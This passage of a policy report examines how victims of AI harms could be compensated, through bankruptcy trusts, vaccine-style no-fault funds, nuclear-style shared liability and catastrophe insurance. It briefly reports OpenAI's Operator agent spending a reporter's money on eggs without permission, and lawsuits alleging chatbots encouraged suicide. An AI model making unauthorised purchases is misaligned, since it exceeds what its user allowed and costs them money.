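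The remaining asset would be shares in the reorganized company, which the Manville and PG&E victims received. Their value could rise or fall. FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold its stake of about 8 percent in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion in 2024. Even if later share issues had cut that stake to 2 percent, it would now be worth more than $40 billion. But Anthropic had not recently caused a disaster when FTX sold. A developer's most valuable staff also hold shares, and if a bankruptcy wiped those out, they could leave for a competitor within a month. Victims would then own part of a company that could no longer build a new model.

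Ordinary shares might also give a trust little influence over safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and an independent body elects most of the directors. A bankruptcy plan could replace this structure, but the trust's lawyers would have to negotiate that change.

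### What the trust would lack

An AI developer could not use section 524(g), so it would have to rely on the court's general powers, as Takata and Piper did. Those plans succeeded, but a buyer or investor in a failed AI developer could not be sure that a court would later block a lawsuit by someone who first used the model after the bankruptcy, and would therefore pay less.

The 2024 ruling in the Purdue case removes another source of money. The obvious contributors to an AI developer's trust would be its largest investors and cloud partners, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have far more money than the developer. After the ruling, they can no longer buy protection from lawsuits by people who do not agree to give up their claims.

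It isn't clear how much victims lose by this. The Sacklers paid more after the ruling than they had offered before it, but they faced lawsuits over their own conduct and the money they had taken. An investor is normally not liable for what a company does, and a business that rents out computers is normally not liable for what its customers run on them. Someone who faces no serious lawsuit will not pay much for a release, whether or not a court can force victims to accept it.

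A partner that helped make safety decisions is in a different position. In one of the suits over ChatGPT, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved the launch of an OpenAI model through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If a court accepted such a claim, Microsoft would have a good reason to contribute. It could buy releases from liability from people who had already sued, but people who had not yet been hurt could not consent. Because hundreds of millions of people use the product, Microsoft would care most about those future claims, so the ruling probably does reduce what such a partner would pay.

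### Should OpenAI be thinking about bankruptcy?

OpenAI's lawyers should arguably already be considering bankruptcy, since the lawsuits against the company are multiplying and it loses money every quarter. A filing would freeze the families' lawsuits before a jury had heard them and put the claims before one judge. Johnson & Johnson tried bankruptcy three times, although it could easily pay its debts.

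The claims now in court are far too small to justify a bankruptcy filing by OpenAI. If all roughly 80 suits were injury cases and each plaintiff won $6 million, as the first individual plaintiff did against Meta and Google, OpenAI would owe $480 million, about 5 percent of one quarter's revenue. A court that followed the Third Circuit would ask whether the company was in real financial distress. OpenAI depends on new investment to cover its losses, so it could show distress more easily than Johnson & Johnson could, but not while investors are still willing to fund it.

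A bankruptcy filing would also not stop some of the most dangerous suits. The automatic stay does not generally prevent a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, so the eight states could continue their suits in their own courts, although they could not collect a money judgment while the bankruptcy case lasts.

The bar date, the deadline for filing claims in the bankruptcy, might do the most damage. It could bring in hundreds of times as many claims as there had been lawsuits, as it did in the Boy Scouts case. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to advertise the deadline to all of them, and law firms would advertise it too. OpenAI's lawyers should study bankruptcy, but filing now would probably create more claims than it resolved. Filing would make more sense if researchers established that chatbots cause a measurable share of psychosis or suicide, because people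 would then bring claims even without a bankruptcy.

### Whether a trust would make developers less careful

Developers might take more risks now if they know that a trust could one day limit what they pay. Trout describes a similar effect when companies expect the government to rescue them. The comparison is only partly right, because a rescue brings in outside money, while a trust usually divides what the company already has. Owners who lose everything in a disaster lose the same amount whether victims sue one by one or claim from a trust.

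The danger comes from plans that let the owners keep some of the company's value, because these weaken their incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $300 billion of harm. The developer can remove the risk by spending $700 million. Owners who expect to lose the whole company if the harm occurs face an expected loss of $1 billion, so they pay for the precaution. But if they expect to settle all claims through a $40 billion trust and keep the other $60 billion, their expected loss is only $400 million, so they release the model without the precaution.

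A developer close to failing has even less incentive to take care. Its owners will lose nearly everything if they do nothing, so they have little more to lose if they rush out a release that might save the company and it goes wrong. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation offers some protection, because its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce that duty, so it gives an injured person no claim.

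The main safeguard is the Chapter 11 rule that owners generally keep nothing unless creditors receive full payment or vote to accept less. This protection depends on how creditors vote, and in a mass tort case a few law firms with thousands of clients each can decide the result.

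## Funds set up before the harm occurs

A trust divides what a company has left after it has hurt people. Other schemes raise money before anyone is hurt, or at least commit a whole industry to pay, so a victim's compensation does not depend on whether one company survives. The United States has had such a scheme for nuclear power since 1957 and one for vaccines since 1988.

### A tax on every vaccine

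In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove manufacturers out of the market, and Congress feared shortages. It created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays injured people regardless of fault. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a shot against measles, mumps and rubella.

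An injured person has to file a petition against the government in a federal court before she can sue the manufacturer. A table lists the injuries that the program presumes each vaccine can cause, with a time limit for the first symptom. If she goes into anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a tetanus shot, the court presumes that the shot caused it unless the government proves another cause. If her injury is not in the table or began too late, she has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

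She can recover her medical costs and lost wages, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. The program pays $250,000 for a death. Congress chose these figures in 1986, when $250,000 was worth roughly $750,000 in today's money. The program pays lawyers separately and forbids them to charge their clients, so she keeps her whole award.

By August 2026 people had filed 30,096 petitions, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs the program. Of these, 13,310 had succeeded and 13,360 had been dismissed, and the program had paid out about $5.6 billion. Claimants succeed more often now than they used to. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) puts the success rate at about 85 percent for cases decided between June 2024 and November 2025.

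About 3,400 petitions are still pending, and a decision typically takes two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, the officials who decide these cases, however many petitions are filed. The delay is not due to a lack of money, because the fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, enough for more than 22 years of payments at that year's rate.

The vaccine program is cheaper to run than lawsuits, but the gap has narrowed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites estimates that victims get about half of the money in injury lawsuits and 85 percent in the vaccine program. HRSA's payment records show that victims have received 89 percent over the program's whole life, but only 69 percent in fiscal 2025, because awards have become smaller and lawyers' fees have risen. Neither HRSA figure includes the cost of the program's own staff.

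A no-fault program can also pay very few of its claimants. HRSA runs a second program, for Covid-19 vaccines and other emergency products, that requires stronger medical evidence, doesn't cover lawyers' fees and gives most people only a year to file. By June 2026 it had received 14,760 claims and compensated 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

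### Nuclear power's shared bill

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with an accident too large for any one power company or insurer. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, however careful it has been. It pays this in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the shared charge comes to roughly $15 billion. (*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives about $13 billion, which is close to the total before an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

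| Layer | Who pays | Limit | In a $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Charge after the accident | All reactor operators | About $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Everything above that | Nobody, unless Congress acts | None set | $24.5 billion |

The industry's liability ends at the top of the second layer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as covering the rest, but the law only commits Congress to reviewing the accident and taking whatever action it finds necessary to compensate people fully. If claims look likely to exceed the limit, only 15 percent of the money can be paid out before a court approves a plan for distributing it. The plan must reserve some money for injuries that appear later, a safeguard the Manville Trust needed in 1988.

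No American accident has tested the upper layers. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million. Tokyo Electric has paid more than $60 billion in compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident, about four times the American limit.

A shared charge would be riskier for people harmed by AI than for victims of a power plant accident. A power company can usually keep selling electricity after another company's accident. But there are only a few large AI developers, and a disaster at one could destroy investors' confidence in the others just when they had to pay the charge.

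### No-fault funds for AI injuries

Scholars have proposed compensation funds for AI since at least 2019, when *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* suggested "AI guarantee schemes."

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests an industry-financed fund for losses caused by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on their own. The fund would have a fixed schedule of payments for different kinds of loss. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, a loss hardly anyone would sue over. The most practical version of the fund would start small, perhaps with a pilot that covers only unauthorized payments above a minimum amount. The minimum would exclude the egg purchase, but without one the fund could spend more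 on checking claims than on paying them.

Joining the fund would have to be compulsory. If developers had a choice, those with the safest products would leave rather than pay for their competitors' mistakes, and the cost to the rest would rise.

A broader European design takes its definitions from the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that provide these systems would pay into the fund, or their distributors would if the provider was outside the EU. The fund would compensate death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological injury without proof of a defect, and it could try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Claims for property losses would still go to court. A general chatbot is not ordinarily on the high-risk list, so the families now suing OpenAI would probably get nothing.

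*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund modeled on the vaccine program. The proposal concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which a government lets companies test new products under supervision and exempts them from some rules. Such a test can injure someone even if the company follows all the sandbox's terms. Public money is easier to justify here than elsewhere because the government agreed to the test.

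An industry fund could also help people whom a single company's trust cannot. Every EU country must have a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and motor insurers commonly pay for it. An AI fund could similarly pay the woman who sent $9,000 to a caller with her grandson's cloned voice, even though she cannot say whose software cloned it. She would still need some evidence that the voice was a clone.

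Under Article 8(5) of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, member states may set up such funds or use existing compensation schemes, preferably without public money. These would cover people who get no compensation because no company is liable or because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. States have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, but Article 8(5) is optional.

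### Insurance against catastrophes

Trout would require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more in insurance against specific catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and almost none to offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

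Since ordinary insurers would not sell that much cover, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mutual would return any surplus to the developers and fund research that makes accidents less likely. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. A developer could not satisfy the rule by insuring itself through a subsidiary, because the risk would stay with the developer.

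In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout borrows more of the nuclear model by proposing that the developer alone be strictly liable for a catastrophe, up to a limit. He doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. But $2 billion of insurance covers only 1 percent of $200 billion, so victims would depend on the developer's own money for most of the rest.

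*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for risks that no insurer will take. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. Experts would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, which rewards honesty if most of the others are honest too. Developers would also take part in the survey, but because they would gain from playing down the risk, the scheme would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

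The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes making developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, but its proposal would not raise any money. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill from July 2026 that defines a catastrophe as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that release their models for anyone to download would be liable for such catastrophes for five years after the release, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The bill would also cancel contracts that make customers cover a developer's losses.

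The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months, so 100 separate suicides in a year could qualify if the families proved that one model caused them. The bill is therefore more useful for diffuse harms than its title suggests. With only 99 deaths, however, ordinary law would apply to every family's claim. The summary also includes no fund or compulsory insurance, so the bill would increase what a developer owed its victims but wouldn't help them collect if the developer couldn't pay.

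Victims in other countries may also be unable to claim against the developer. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives a patient false information, she may have a claim against the local company, but it is unclear whether she has one against the American developer. Treaties provide better for foreign victims of nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country responsible for the plant at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million.

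Tran does not propose a specific fund for AI and doubts that rivals such as the United States and China would agree on one. A no-fault program that international agencies ran during the Covid-19 pandemic is a more hopeful precedent. It compensated people for vaccine injuries even in countries with weak courts, but governments and manufacturers urgently wanted those vaccines delivered.

### What a 1 percent levy would pay for

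A 1 percent levy on $50 billion of yearly revenue would raise $500 million a year. OpenAI's revenue alone is now close to $50 billion, so a levy on the whole industry would raise more. The $500 million would come to about 63 cents for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025, less than the tax on a flu shot.

| Bill | Amount | Years of levy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths at the sample grid's top value | $450 million | 0.9 |
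| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | 3 |
| Johnson & Johnson's talc settlement | $5.5 billion | 11 |
| Guaranteed part of Meta's settlement with the states | $12 billion | 24 |
| Extreme year of cyberattacks, insured losses | $30 billion | 60 |
| Major cyberattack, all losses over five years | $1.1 trillion | 2,200 |

The last two rows are 2023 estimates for the United States that Trout collected. They give an idea of what a large failure of shared software could cost, though neither is a forecast about AI.

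The levy could comfortably pay for a steady number of grave injuries, and could also absorb a settlement like Anthropic's every few years. It could not pay for a catastrophe. Even if the fund paid nobody for ten years and earned 4 percent a year, it would hold only about $6 billion. A levy of 10 percent would raise $5 billion a year, but that is a heavy charge on companies, some of which still lose money. Victims of a catastrophe would need a shared charge like the nuclear industry's, government money, or both.

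### Setting the price

Nobody knows how many people AI will injure, so 1 percent could be far too much or too little. Haykel calls the lack of data a critical bottleneck. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out insurers' traditional criteria, including that losses occur at random and that the largest possible loss has a limit. But a flaw in one model can injure many users at once, and nobody can put a limit on the worst case.

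But a fund can start with a guess and correct it. The vaccine tax has produced a large surplus, and Congress could lower the tax. Haykel recommends compulsory reporting of AI accidents, which would improve the guess. Trout notes that American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. Most of that loss fell on ordinary property policies, however, which makes the low payout less reassuring. Trout also finds that insurers cope with risks they have recognized but cannot measure, and fail ruinously with risks they never considered. Insurers now recognize the risk of chatbot injuries, but they might not have considered a new kind of catastrophe.

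### Whether developers would take less care

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* notes that no-fault schemes can encourage carelessness. A flat levy clearly does this. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $25 billion and so pay $250 million a year. If one spends $100 million on safeguards that halve the injuries its product causes, its levy stays the same, and its competitor benefits equally from the lower cost of claims. Trout thinks funds of this type create the worst incentives of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation. Vaccine manufacturers face such regulation, since they must prove a vaccine's safety to the government before selling it, but AI developers generally face no such test.

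A fund could restore the incentive by charging more to developers whose products cause more injuries. It could also pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer responsible, as the American fund for oil spills does. Haykel mentions a third option from car insurance. Some states have no-fault payments for minor injuries but still allow lawsuits over severe ones. This approach would suit AI well because a fund is most useful for losses too small to sue over.

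In a mutual, competitors also press each other to prevent accidents, because they would share the cost. American nuclear operators must join an institute that inspects their plants. According to Trout, the institute once took warnings that managers had ignored to a company's board, and the chief executive lost his job. But AI developers compete much harder with each other than power companies do, and they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model.

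### Who bears the loss

Tran worries most that with government funds, the public would pay for the damage while private companies kept the profits. Vaccines protect people who never receive them, which helps to justify public support, but it is harder to argue that a companion chatbot benefits people who don't use it.

An industry levy largely avoids this problem. Developers would probably pass it on to customers, but a 1 percent levy adds only 20 cents to a $20 subscription, and it would be paid by the people who use the product. Deciding who pays for a catastrophe is harder. Trout argues that no government can credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so taxpayers already carry the risk without being paid for it, and charging developers beforehand at least brings in some money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that Price-Anderson has made a modest profit for the government. That is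 true so far, but a profit made before a major accident doesn't show that the charges would cover one.

### Who decides what counts as an AI injury

Tran also expects disputes over which events a fund should cover. Almost any loss could soon involve AI in some way. If a man misses a flight because an assistant gave him the wrong time, a fund would have to decide whether that is an AI injury, a travel problem or his own mistake.

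The vaccine program handles this with its table. The health secretary can change the table only after consulting a commission, publishing a proposal and holding a public hearing. The commission's members include doctors, representatives of injured children, and lawyers for both victims and manufacturers. People whose injuries are not in the table can still have their claims heard, so the table does not have to be complete.

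The system survived a severe challenge when about 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Special masters heard test cases in detail and found no good evidence for the claims. In 2011 and 2012 the program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, most of them about autism. Paying all 5,000 families the program's average award of about $378,000 would have cost about $1.9 billion. However, the table also depends on who holds office. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, had claimed for years that vaccines cause autism.

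A table for AI could begin with a few injuries that are easy to define. One entry could create a presumption that a chatbot contributed to a suicide if the chat log shows that the chatbot encouraged it in the 30 days before the death. Families outside that limit would have to prove that the chatbot contributed, even if the person last used it 31 days before the death. The table would also need updates for new models, and changing the vaccine table can take years.
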